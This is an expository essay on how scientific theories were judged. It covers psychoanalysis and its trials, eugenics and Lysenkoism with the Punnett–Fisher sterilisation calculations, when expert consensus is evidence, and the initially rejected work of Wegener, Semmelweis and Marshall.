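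These objections undermine Eysenck's suggestion that psychotherapy might do harm, but they do not show that psychoanalysis worked. The 80% figure came from reports that, like the early reports on lobotomy, had no untreated comparison group. Wampold says the dispute prompted researchers to run controlled trials. In 1977 Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass combined the results of hundreds of studies and found that the average patient who had psychotherapy was better off than 75% of people in the control groups, according to the National Elf Service's *Psychotherapy for adult depression*. Those studies covered many kinds of therapy, most much shorter than psychoanalysis.

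### The change marked by DSM-III

DSM-I described neuroses in terms of anxiety and the unconscious defences patients used against it. In 1980, DSM-III instead defined most disorders by lists of symptoms and took no position on their causes. It kept the word "neurosis" mainly in brackets after some of the new names, as a concession to psychoanalysts who had protested.

Psychiatrists often disagreed on diagnoses, and DSM-III's editors wanted them to agree. Two psychiatrists can more easily check whether a patient has panic attacks than whether the patient has a repressed conflict. Drug researchers and insurers also needed definite categories. DSM-III therefore ended the use of psychoanalysis as the official language of American psychiatry, although no one had shown that Freud's theory was false. Psychiatrists had found that they could classify and treat patients without deciding whether it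 was true.

### Whether the therapy works and whether the theory is true

Modern psychodynamic therapy developed from psychoanalysis but is usually shorter, and it concentrates on a patient's emotions and relationships. The psychoanalyst Peter Fonagy (2015) described it as "on the retreat around the world" because of doubts about its scientific credibility. The evidence that it helps is now fairly good. Moser, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Long‐Term Psychodynamic Psychotherapy for Depression*, combined 16 randomised trials of therapy lasting at least nine months, with 1,992 participants in total. The therapy reduced depression by 0.34 standard deviations more than the comparison treatments did. This means a randomly chosen patient from the therapy group would do better than one from the comparison group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

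The advantage was 0.27 when the comparison was limited to structured treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which trains patients to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Moser and colleagues had concerns about bias in most of the trials, and Fonagy was one of the team. Shorter psychodynamic treatments seem to work about as well as CBT. *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a 12-week trial for anxiety, found that patients in both treatments improved more than people on a waiting list, with no significant difference between the two treatments. But CBT has been studied much more. *Comparative effectiveness of short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy and cognitive behavioral therapy* cites an analysis of 331 depression trials, of which 211 studied CBT and only 21 studied psychodynamic therapy.

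None of these trials tests whether repressed wishes cause neuroses. *Freud's 'Tally' Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy* argues that researchers too often neglect the difference between showing that a therapy works and showing that its theory explains why. Patients may benefit from regular attention, hope or a good relationship with the therapist, which many therapies provide. The success of CBT also counts against the tally argument, because it shows that patients can recover without the insight that Freud thought only psychoanalysis could supply.

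### Present defenders of parts of Freud

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave up many of Freud's general laws, including the one about paranoia, but defended Freud's way of understanding individuals, which he saw as an extension of the ordinary practice of explaining people by their wishes and fears. In The New York Review of Books, he and Grünbaum discussed an elderly man who fell asleep whenever he heard stock market reports on the radio. More than fifty years earlier, the man's father had told him to listen to these reports. Nagel thought an unconscious conflict about the father was the only credible explanation, but Grünbaum suggested that the man might have been bored. Grünbaum also objected that people's intuitions differ and are no basis for choosing between Freud and later analysts who rejected his central claims.

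Howard Shevrin, a psychologist and psychoanalyst, sought evidence that did not depend on such intuitions. Analysts chose words they thought were related to the unconscious cause of a patient's phobia, and Shevrin's team recorded the patient's brain responses to them. He reported in the same exchange that the responses grouped the words together only when they appeared too briefly for the patient to notice. This is the kind of novel prediction that Popper asked for. If other laboratories reproduced the result, it would support the idea that the mind treats some material differently when it is unconscious, but not the idea that this material caused the phobia.

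In 2018, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms defended a broader core of psychoanalysis, arguing that people are born with emotional needs, learn in childhood how to meet them, and mostly do so unconsciously. Many psychologists who reject Freud would accept much of this. Experiments have shown that much thinking happens outside awareness, but Grünbaum points out that the processes behind memory and perception are very different from Freud's store of forbidden wishes. Evidence for unconscious thought in general therefore does little to favour Freud's theory over rival ones.

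## Eugenics and Lysenkoism

Eugenics was a movement to improve the inherited qualities of a population by influencing who had children. Lysenkoism was a Soviet campaign against the science of genetics, led from the 1930s by the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Psychoanalysis had spread by persuasion, but governments also backed eugenics and Lysenkoism. Many leading geneticists supported eugenics voluntarily, whereas most Soviet geneticists rejected Lysenko's theory, and the state dismissed, imprisoned or killed many of them for it.

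### Galton, Davenport and the Eugenics Record Office

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In 1900 biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which showed that plants inherit some traits through separate factors, now called genes. A recessive trait appears only in individuals who receive the gene for it from both parents. Those who receive the gene from only one parent are carriers, who do not show the trait but can pass on the gene.

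Charles Davenport, an American biologist, thought many human troubles followed the same pattern. In 1910 he opened the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, with money from the Harriman family and later from the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Its staff collected family histories of crime, poverty and "feeble-mindedness", a loose term then used for intellectual disability. In *Eugenics*, the historian Paul (2001) quotes Davenport's 1912 prediction that segregating such people during their reproductive years for one generation would reduce "the crop of defectives" to practically nothing.

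Scientific support for eugenics was broad. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, reject the later view that it was a hobby of cranks. Their main example is Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who supported eugenics all his life. Reginald Punnett, professor of genetics at Cambridge, wrote in an early textbook that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea", meaning that education did nothing for the next generation. Supporters came from both the left and the right. J. B. S. Haldane, later a Communist, helped to found a eugenics society at Oxford, and the biologist Julian Huxley argued for eugenics in a left-wing magazine (Huxley, 1924, *Eugenics and heredity*).

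### Family pedigrees as evidence

The best-known pedigree came from Henry Goddard, a psychologist at a New Jersey institution for people with intellectual disabilities. In 1912 he published a book tracing one resident's ancestry to a soldier of the American Revolution, whom he called Martin Kallikak. Goddard believed Martin had fathered a son by a feeble-minded barmaid before marrying a respectable woman. He counted 480 of the barmaid's descendants, classed 143 as feeble-minded and 46 as normal, and left the rest as unknown or doubtful. He found almost nothing wrong among the wife's 496 descendants.

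Goddard's comparison of the two Kallikak families looked like a natural experiment because both seemed to descend from the same man, Martin Kallikak. But the families had also differed in wealth, schooling and reputation for more than a century. Goddard's fieldworker judged many people she had never met, including the dead, from what neighbours remembered. Later genealogists concluded that the man at the head of the "bad" family was probably not Martin's son.

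The Record Office worked in much the same way. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) quotes a fieldworker's description of a man who had died almost fifty years earlier, whom a few old settlers remembered as "a peculiar, silly old fellow" who drank and stole sheep. Davenport published pedigrees of pellagra, a disease caused by a poor diet, as evidence that it was hereditary. In 1919 he attributed the love of the sea in naval families to a recessive gene.

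Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose work on fruit flies had shown that genes lie on chromosomes, accepted in *Human Inheritance* (1925) that people inherit many physical malformations. But he pointed out that relatives also share homes, habits and diets, so a pedigree of crime or drunkenness cannot show whether the cause is biological.

### Sterilisation laws

Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty other states followed. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state forcibly sterilise people in institutions. Virginia had presented Carrie Buck, her mother and her baby as three generations of mental defect. The baby later made her school's honour roll. By the 1970s, American states had sterilised more than 60,000 people. Germany's 1933 law led to about 400,000 sterilisations. Paul lists Japan and the Scandinavian countries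 among the others that adopted compulsory sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940.

Britain never passed a sterilisation law. In 1931 the House of Commons rejected a bill for voluntary sterilisation by 167 votes to 89, partly because members doubted that people classed as mentally deficient could consent. In *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (2021), Bodmer and colleagues stress that Fisher wanted sterilisation to be strictly voluntary. That fairly describes the British campaign, but it is hard to reconcile with a reference he wrote in 1948 for a geneticist who had worked with the Nazis. Aylward and colleagues quote him as saying that he too would have supported the Nazis' wish to benefit "the German racial stock".

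### Factual claims and values

Eugenicists claimed that mental and social traits were mainly hereditary, that people with undesirable traits were having more children than others, and that controlling reproduction would change the population quickly. Evidence could refute these claims. Eugenicists also made value judgements, above all that the state was justified in overriding a person's wish to have children for the good of future generations. A person could accept all the factual claims and still oppose sterilisation, or doubt most of them and support it because keeping people in institutions was expensive. Paul finds that many advocates of sterilisation did not care whether feeble-mindedness came from heredity or environment, because they thought those who had it would be bad parents either way.

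### Punnett's calculation

In 1917 Punnett examined the claim that eugenics would work quickly. Like almost all geneticists at the time, he assumed that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene.

Suppose that this version of the gene, or allele, makes up a fraction q of all copies in the population. If people choose partners without regard to it, a fraction q² will inherit two copies and have the trait, and 2q(1 − q) will be carriers. G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg worked this out independently in 1908. If the trait affects 1 person in 100, then q is 0.1 and 18% of people are carriers. Only a tenth of the copies are in people who show the trait, so sterilising those people would not affect the other nine-tenths.

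If nobody with the trait has children, all the parents come from the remaining fraction, 1 − q². Carriers supply all the copies that reach the next generation, so the new frequency is

q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q)

Repeating this for n generations gives q / (1 + nq). Put another way, 1/q increases by exactly one each generation, which makes the time needed easy to read off:

| People with the trait | q | 1/q | Generations since the row above |
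|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10 | – |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0316 | 31.6 | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 68 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00316 | 316.2 | 216 |

The total is 306 generations, or about 8,000 years. Progress slows as the trait becomes rarer because carriers hold a growing share of the gene's copies.

Punnett was a eugenicist, but opponents of sterilisation used his figures in pamphlets and at a British Medical Association debate in 1923. The Eugenics Society, Britain's main eugenic organisation, encouraged Fisher to reply.

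### Fisher's reply and Tredgold's objection

In 1924 Fisher used the same formula, but to calculate how much sterilisation would achieve in the first few generations. After one generation q falls from 0.1 to 0.1/1.1, or 0.0909, so the share of people with the trait falls from 1% to 0.826%, a reduction of 17.4%. After three generations the reduction is about 41%. Fisher added that people with the trait often had children with each other, which would make sterilisation work faster than Punnett had calculated.

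Punnett and Fisher had both calculated correctly. Punnett had shown that eugenics could not come close to eliminating a recessive trait in any useful time, and Fisher that it could make a common one noticeably rarer. Fisher's result depends heavily on the trait being common. If a trait affects 1 person in 10,000, sterilising everyone affected in one generation reduces its frequency by only 2%.

*Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes how the 17.4% figure was received. The Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Its president, Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for another paper, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. But in 1930 the psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold called the figure absurd. In his experience, only about 5% of people certified as mentally deficient had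 parents who were also certified, so sterilising such parents could prevent at most about 5% of cases.

Tredgold's observation also tested the genetic assumption. In the single-gene model, both parents of an affected child carry the allele, and each has a one-in-ten chance of carrying a second copy. If affected people have as many children as anyone else, the share of affected children with at least one affected parent should therefore be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The gap between 19% and the observed 5% meant that many cases had other causes, that affected people already had few children, or that the authorities had failed to certify many affected parents. Either of the first two explanations would make Fisher's estimate too high.

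The society stopped using the number within months. Its secretary, Carlos Blacker, complained that Fisher now described it as an academic calculation to correct the misuse of Punnett's calculation. After losing the vote in Parliament, the society argued instead that poor people should have the same access to sterilisation as the rich.

### Why a sound calculation did not end the policy

Paul reports that eugenicists responded to Punnett's result by effectively dropping the claim that they could eliminate feeble-mindedness in a generation or two, but she finds no sign that anyone committed to eugenics gave it up. They had no logical need to, because the calculation concerned only how fast the policy would work. Herbert Jennings, a zoologist who explained the mathematics to the public and criticised much eugenic research, still wrote that "every case saved is a gain". In the 1920s most people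 even saw the large number of carriers as a reason to extend eugenics by identifying those carriers.

The calculation also kept the most doubtful assumption, that a single recessive gene caused intellectual disability. Punnett and Fisher argued about how fast selection could remove such a gene, but intellectual disability has many causes, including a great many different genes, infections and injuries at birth. Some eugenicists knew that the single-gene theory had problems and thought they hardly mattered. *Feeble-mindedness*, a review of Goddard's work by the editor of the *Journal of Heredity*, acknowledged that visible traits are complex but called this "a question of secondary importance". It considered it more important that the defect was largely hereditary and threatened the race. Three decades later, Slater (1948), in *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, pointed out that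 simply inherited defects rarely affect as many as 1 person in 5,000, and moved the argument to common differences in temperament.

### The critics and the Carnegie Institution

Detailed criticism came as early as 1913, when David Heron, who worked in London under the statistician Karl Pearson, accused Davenport's group of contradicting itself and collecting data with a bias towards Mendelism. Heron and Pearson were eugenicists who feared that careless work would discredit the cause. Their school of statisticians had long quarrelled with the Mendelians, which made their objections easier to dismiss as partisan. Spencer and Paul (2000), in *The failure of a scientific critique*, examine the dispute as part of that quarrel.

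Other critics attacked particular claims. Harry Laughlin, who ran the Record Office under Davenport, told Congress that southern and eastern Europeans were over-represented in American prisons. Joseph Gilman, a business professor, showed in 1924 that Laughlin had compared prisoners counted in 1921 with a census from 1910, although the immigrant population had grown in between. Laughlin had also not adjusted for age or sex, although most prisoners and many immigrants were young men. Jennings disputed Laughlin's genetic argument in written testimony to Congress, insisting that the same genes can produce very different results in different conditions.

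Hermann Muller, who later won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, told a eugenics congress in 1932 that nobody could judge people's heredity while their opportunities were so unequal. He objected to eugenics under capitalism but hoped for a better version under socialism.

Much of the criticism stayed private. In 1915 Morgan wrote to Davenport to resign from a breeders' committee because it claimed more than it could justify. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution's president asked Morgan and other geneticists about the research at Cold Spring Harbor, and they told him most of it was second- or third-rate. The institution kept funding it. Visiting committees in the 1930s found that the Record Office had spent heavily on records that hardly anyone used. Davenport retired, Laughlin's health failed, and the funding stopped on 31 December 1939. Allen thinks scientific criticism had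 its greatest effect on foundations such as the Carnegie Institution. It barely affected the movement's leaders, although Goddard and the psychologist Carl Brigham later withdrew claims about heredity and intelligence.

### The decline of eugenics after the war

Historians once gave genetics much of the credit for ending eugenics, and Nils Roll-Hansen and Daniel Kevles still think it played an important part. Diane Paul objects mainly that the timing doesn't fit. Geneticists knew by the 1910s that many genes can affect one trait and that selection against a rare recessive trait is slow, yet governments passed and enforced sterilisation laws more vigorously in the 1930s.

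Nazi crimes discredited eugenics with much of the public, but not with all scientists. In the 1950s and 1960s, Muller, Huxley and Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, were among those who argued that society should take more control of human heredity. Eugenics did not become disreputable among people who spoke publicly about genetics until the mid-1970s, after movements for civil rights, patients' rights and women's rights had made reproduction a private matter.

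Paul acknowledges that such arguments are weak. Scientific discoveries can take decades to affect opinion, and a historian who does not fix the period in advance can always choose a convenient end date. Still, her account explains, as the older one does not, why the same formula seemed to justify a search for carriers in the 1920s but seemed by the 1970s to prove that eugenics was futile.

### Lysenko's wheat

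Muller moved to the Soviet Union in 1933 to work with Nikolai Vavilov, a plant geneticist who had built one of the world's largest seed collections. Vavilov had at first encouraged Lysenko, a young agronomist from Ukraine who was becoming known for a wheat treatment.

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs weeks of cold before it will flower. If they moisten and chill the seed first, they can sow it in spring. The German botanist Gustav Gassner demonstrated this in 1918. Lysenko called the method vernalisation and promoted it as a way to raise harvests, which had collapsed after the state forced peasants onto collective farms. Plant breeders needed about ten years to produce a new variety, but Lysenko promised results in two or three.

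The effect on flowering was real, but Lysenko's evidence for higher yields came largely from questionnaires sent to farms, whose managers had good reason not to report failure. Petr Konstantinov and his colleagues compared treated and untreated wheat at dozens of sites over five years, and in 1936 reported almost no difference in average yield.

Lysenko also denied that genes exist. He taught that heredity belongs to the whole organism, and that changing a plant's conditions at the right stage changes what its offspring inherit. He claimed to have turned winter wheat into spring wheat this way. His experiment began with two plants, one of which died, and the survivor may have been a hybrid. Biologists have since found that vernalised plants keep a chemical memory of the cold but erase it when they form seeds, so their offspring need cold again.

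Natalia Ermolaeva, one of Lysenko's students, tried to refute Mendel directly. When a breeder crosses two pea plants that each carry one recessive allele, Mendel's law predicts that about three-quarters of the offspring will show the dominant trait. Ermolaeva reported that many families of peas departed from this ratio. In 1940 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov pointed out that chance should produce such departures. In families of 12 plants, an average of 9 will show the dominant trait, but only about a quarter of families will have exactly 9. Kolmogorov calculated how widely the families should vary by chance and showed that Ermolaeva's figures fitted well, so she had confirmed Mendel's law. Lysenko replied that mathematics could not settle a question in biology.

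### Vavilov's death and the 1948 session

In Lysenko's case, scientists had run the tests, and the Soviet state protected his theory from the results. Stalin applauded Lysenko at a farm congress in 1935, and in 1938 Lysenko became president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. His two immediate predecessors had been shot. The secret police arrested the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov in 1940. His death sentence was later commuted to imprisonment, and he died in prison in 1943. Other prominent geneticists, including Georgii Karpechenko and Solomon Levit, were executed.

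Genetics survived in some Soviet laboratories until the academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Several speakers defended it. On the last day Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had already approved his report, and three of the defenders then recanted. Universities stopped teaching genetics, laboratories destroyed their stocks of fruit flies, and many biologists lost their jobs. The authorities dismissed or imprisoned more than 3,000 biologists over the whole campaign.

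Lysenko remained influential after Stalin's death. About 300 scientists signed a protest to the party leadership in 1955 and he resigned the presidency the next year, but Nikita Khrushchev supported him and he briefly returned to it in 1961. In June 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against electing one of Lysenko's allies to the Academy of Sciences, and the members rejected the candidate in a secret ballot. Khrushchev fell from power that October. In 1965 Lysenko lost control of the academy's Institute of Genetics, and an official commission found that the records of his experimental farm did not support his claims about breeding cows with richer milk. His fall did not require a new discovery, since Konstantinov's trials were by then almost thirty years old.

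### When agreement among experts is evidence

Agreement supports a claim only if experts would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. After August 1948, Soviet biologists would have endorsed Lysenko in public whether he was right or wrong, so their endorsement was not evidence for his theories. The secret ballot of 1964 was strong evidence of what members believed, because they could vote against Lysenko's ally anonymously. An outsider who knew what happened to people who disagreed could see this without knowing any genetics.

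Eugenics is harder to judge because its critics risked much less than Lysenko's. The public still saw more agreement than there was, since people like Morgan expressed their doubts only in letters. Institutions also stayed quiet to preserve unity. In 1934 a member of Britain's Genetical Society proposed that it speak publicly about scientific claims on heredity, with Nazi statements about Jewish "blood" in mind. Haldane, its president, sympathised but feared splitting the society, and members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five.

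Shared interests made the agreement even weaker as evidence. Davenport's funding depended on the promise of eugenics, and the Eugenics Society had paid the young Fisher £100 a year for a quarter of his time. Most British eugenicists belonged to the professional classes, whose children were especially valuable according to the theory. They may have been sincere, but given these interests, they might well have agreed even if the evidence was poor. Claims that went against the speaker's interests deserved more weight. Punnett, for example, published a result that was awkward for his own cause, and Heron attacked the data of fellow eugenicists.

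Expert agreement is also stronger evidence when the experts reached it separately. By the 1920s geneticists in many countries had crossed peas, maize and flies and found Mendel's ratios for themselves. Their agreement about feeble-mindedness rested on far fewer studies, many of them by Goddard and Davenport, so the number of geneticists who accepted those pedigrees added little evidence beyond the pedigrees themselves. Even if they had all agreed, geneticists would have had no special authority on whether a government may sterilise people against their will, because nothing in their training was relevant to that question.

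## Correct theories that experts rejected

Experts have also rejected theories that later proved right, including those of Alfred Wegener, who argued that continents move; Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors disinfect their hands; and Barry Marshall, who drank a culture of bacteria to show that they harm the stomach. Each theory was partly wrong or thinly supported when experts first rejected it. Popular histories often claim instead that each man had proof and his colleagues were too proud to look at it.

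### Wegener's case for moving continents

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Similar fossils and rock formations occur on continents now separated by oceans. Ancient climates also seemed out of place, since ice sheets had once covered lands now near the equator.

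Before Wegener, geologists explained the matching fossils on separate continents by arguing that the Earth had shrunk as it cooled, and that the land between the continents had collapsed to become ocean floor. In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes describes how this theory broke down in the early twentieth century. Gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser rock, a balance called isostasy, so they could not sink. The discovery that radioactive rocks produce heat also undermined the idea of steady cooling. Wegener agreed that the continents had once been connected, but proposed that they had moved apart sideways.

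Wegener had more trouble explaining what moved the continents. He suggested a slight force from the Earth's rotation and the pull of the tides, but the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak. Critics also found a contradiction in the theory. The ocean floor had to be weak enough for continents to plough through it, yet strong enough to crumple their front edges into mountains. Wegener also believed that longitude measurements showed Greenland moving west by tens of metres a year, hundreds of times faster than continents actually move.

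The American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on the theory in New York in November 1926. Its organiser, the Dutch oil geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured drift, but most American speakers opposed it. Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago repeated another geologist's remark that accepting Wegener's hypothesis would mean forgetting seventy years of learning and starting again.

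### Why American geologists resisted more than others

Oreskes rejects the common textbook explanation that geologists dismissed drift because it had no mechanism. Reginald Daly of Harvard proposed that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer, and the Irish geologist John Joly proposed that radioactive heat periodically melts the rock beneath them. The British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that this heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer under the crust, and that these currents carry the continents along. Geologists now accept a version of Holmes's idea.

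Oreskes is right that candidate mechanisms for continental drift existed, but Holmes developed his, currents in the mantle, after the New York symposium, and nobody could observe them. Holmes warned that ideas invented to meet the theory's needs had no scientific value until independent evidence supported them.

The difference between countries is better evidence for her view, because physics was the same everywhere. Americans went so far as to call drift "unscientific", while Europeans were more receptive, according to Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*. She gives three reasons:

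- American geologists believed in comparing several hypotheses and staying close to observation. Wegener seemed to have started with his conclusion and then looked for support.
- Two American geodesists had predicted gravity across the United States very accurately by assuming that mountains stand high because the rock under them is lighter. Drift implied that compression had made the crust thicker in some places, which conflicted with this assumption.
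- Geologists interpreted the past by assuming that it resembled the present. In Wegener's theory, the present arrangement of continents was only one of many, so a familiar set of fossils might not indicate a familiar climate.

The American science-education group NCSE writes in *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* that few North American geologists worked in the southern hemisphere, where continental drift explained the most. Alexander du Toit, who worked there, published a long defence of the theory in 1937, but it made little impression in the United States.

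Some of this resistance was reasonable. In 1922 the American seismologist Harry Fielding Reid pointed out that several earlier attempts to deduce the Earth's features from one grand hypothesis had failed. The Americans were less careful about their own alternative. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. Many geologists accepted these bridges, although the only evidence for them was the fossils they were meant to explain. O'Hara (2018), in *Continental Drift*, quotes Willis as still calling drift "a fairytale" in 1944.

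### The magnetic stripes on the sea floor

In the 1950s British geophysicists found that the magnetism of old rocks pointed away from the present poles. Either the poles or the continents had moved, and by the end of the decade a comparison of rocks from India and Australia suggested that the continents had. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of currents. He proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, spreads outwards on both sides, and sinks back into the Earth at deep trenches.

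In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge worked out how to test this. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field has reversed many times. If the floor spreads, it should have stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, parallel to the ridge and matching on either side. Lava flows on land give the dates of the reversals, so geologists could also predict the spacing. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago. If the floor moves away from the ridge at 4.5 centimetres a year, the edge of the first stripe should be at

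780,000 × 4.5 cm = 35 km

on each side, and a reversal twice as old should be twice as far out. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.

By 1966 magnetic surveys had confirmed the prediction, and one survey across a ridge in the South Pacific found a pattern that was almost perfectly symmetrical about the ridge. The prediction was novel and gave exact distances, and a fixed ocean floor gave no reason to expect the pattern. Most geologists changed their minds within about two years. But Fano and Macchia note in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that the theory they accepted, plate tectonics, was "quite different from Wegener's original theory". In plate tectonics, continents ride on large plates that include the ocean floor, so they do not plough through it. Critics had correctly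 seen a contradiction in the idea of continents ploughing through the ocean floor, but they were wrong to dismiss drift because of it.

### The two maternity clinics in Vienna

Semmelweis was a Hungarian doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, where many women died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth. Doctors and medical students staffed the First Clinic, and midwives staffed the Second. The hospital assigned women to a clinic by the day of the week they arrived, so the two groups of patients should have been much alike, but far more died in the First Clinic.

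Semmelweis compared the two clinics to eliminate explanations. Bad air over the city would have affected both, and crowding was worse in the Second. Some people blamed fear of the priest, who walked through the First Clinic ringing a bell on his way to dying patients. Semmelweis persuaded him to take another route without the bell, but the death rate did not change. Women who gave birth in the street on their way to hospital fell ill less often than the First Clinic's patients, although nothing about the street should have protected them.

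In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student cut him on the finger during an autopsy. His body showed the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors, who came to the ward from dissecting corpses, were carrying something on their hands, and he had them wash in a chlorine solution. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, date the start of the handwashing to June and give most of the death rates below. The rates for 1841–1846 come from Semmelweis's tables.

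| Period | First Clinic | Second Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| January–May 1847 | 7.8% | 1.0% for the whole of 1847 |
| June–December 1847, with chlorine washing | 3.0% | (as above) |
| 1848, with chlorine washing | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The 1848 figures are the most convincing, because a gap of about six percentage points had disappeared. The hospital's longer history supports the same conclusion. Before 1822, while students learned anatomy from leather models, about 1% of mothers died. The rate rose above 7% the year after students began to dissect corpses.

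### What Semmelweis's critics got right

Semmelweis's colleagues had not seen the results for 1848 when they formed their opinions. His friend Ferdinand von Hebra published the first results late in 1847, and Semmelweis did not publish those for 1848 until his book of 1861. Some popular accounts nonetheless barely allow that critics could be reasonable. *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis*, a medical article, calls him "a beacon of truth" amid ignorance.

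Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, and Johann Klein, who ran the First Clinic, replied that the improvement in 1847 was natural variation. By modern methods, the fall from 7.8% to 3.0% is far too large to be chance if deaths are independent, but childbed fever came in outbreaks. In 1841 the First Clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from 0.74% to 22.55%. The 7.8% rate for early 1847 also came mostly from April and May, when 93 of 606 women died. From January to March, before the washing began, 27 of 928 died, or 2.9%, slightly below the rate with washing.

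Levy also objected that the traces left under a doctor's fingernails were too small to kill anyone. The objection was sensible if the material acted like an ordinary poison, whose effect depends on the dose. Neither man knew that the material contained bacteria, which multiply in the body.

Semmelweis's theory was also too narrow at first, since it blamed only material from corpses. In the autumn of 1847, an infected patient with cancer of the womb apparently passed the fever to women whom doctors examined after her. He then extended the theory to decaying matter from living patients and had doctors wash between examinations. *Ignaz Semmelweis*, a study of how colleagues treated him, reports that his friends left out this extension when they publicized the theory, and that critics used the omission against him. By 1861 he had made the theory too broad, claiming that decaying matter caused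 every case "without a single exception".

Other objections were weaker. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* recounts that the American obstetrician Charles Meigs asked why a contagion should kill new mothers and spare everyone else. But Kolletschka's death had already shown that the disease could kill other people too.

It was therefore reasonable to doubt the theory in early 1848, but unreasonable to prevent others from checking it. That year Josef Skoda, a professor who supported Semmelweis, persuaded the faculty to appoint a commission to examine the results. Klein protested, and the ministry stopped the commission from starting work. Klein had reason to fear its findings, which might have shown that doctors had killed thousands of their patients. Lynøe and colleagues find that many doctors elsewhere adopted chlorine washing while rejecting the theory behind it. In Vienna, the First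 Clinic continued the washing only half-heartedly after Semmelweis left, and the death rate reached 9.1% in 1854.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

In the early 1980s, most doctors thought excess acid caused peptic ulcers, which are sores in the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, but the ulcers often returned.

Bacterial theories of ulcers had existed since the nineteenth century. The usual explanation for their disappearance is a 1954 study by the American doctor Eddy Palmer, who looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people and found none because his staining method was unsuitable. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann analysed articles from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already lost interest. One reason was that Edward Rosenow had blamed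 ulcers on streptococci from the mouth, and the failure of his work on focal infection helped to discredit the idea that bacteria cause ulcers at all.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's stomach. Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him two years later. They tried about thirty times to grow the bacteria, throwing away each culture after two days. In April 1982 the laboratory left a culture in the incubator for five days over the Easter holiday, and the bacteria grew. The species is now called *Helicobacter pylori*. In a study of 100 patients that year, all those with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria, but there were only 13 such patients, according to the Lasker Foundation.

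*Publish or perish*, an essay on scientific careers, describes the reaction as "Nobody believed them," and many specialists did not. In 1983, an Australian conference on digestive diseases accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected Marshall's. Martin Blaser, an expert on infectious diseases, heard Marshall speak that year and thought he was a madman, but soon began studying the bacteria himself. Other researchers quickly confirmed that the bacteria live in the stomach, as the philosopher Paul Thagard (1997) reports in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*.

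Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984. After a week he was vomiting, and a sample showed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He never developed an ulcer, so the experiment showed that the bacteria cause gastritis but not that they cause ulcers. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) calls the evidence about ulcers in the mid-1980s "meager", and adds that even interested specialists disliked hearing Marshall press the claim without careful experiments. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot".

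The experiments came next. From 1985 to 1987 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues randomly assigned 100 patients with duodenal ulcers and the infection to four combinations of drugs, and then compared those who lost the bacteria with those who kept them:

| | Bacteria gone | Bacteria still present |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer healed after 10 weeks | 92% | 61% |
| Ulcer returned within 12 months | 21% | 84% |

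These two groups were not the ones the researchers had assigned at random, so patients who lost the bacteria might have differed in other ways. Critics also suspected that bismuth, which many of the patients had taken, healed ulcers by protecting the stomach lining. An Austrian trial published in 1993 dealt with both problems by adding two antibiotics, without bismuth, to an acid-reducing drug. Ulcers returned in about 85% of patients who took the acid-reducing drug alone and in fewer than 10% of those who also took antibiotics.

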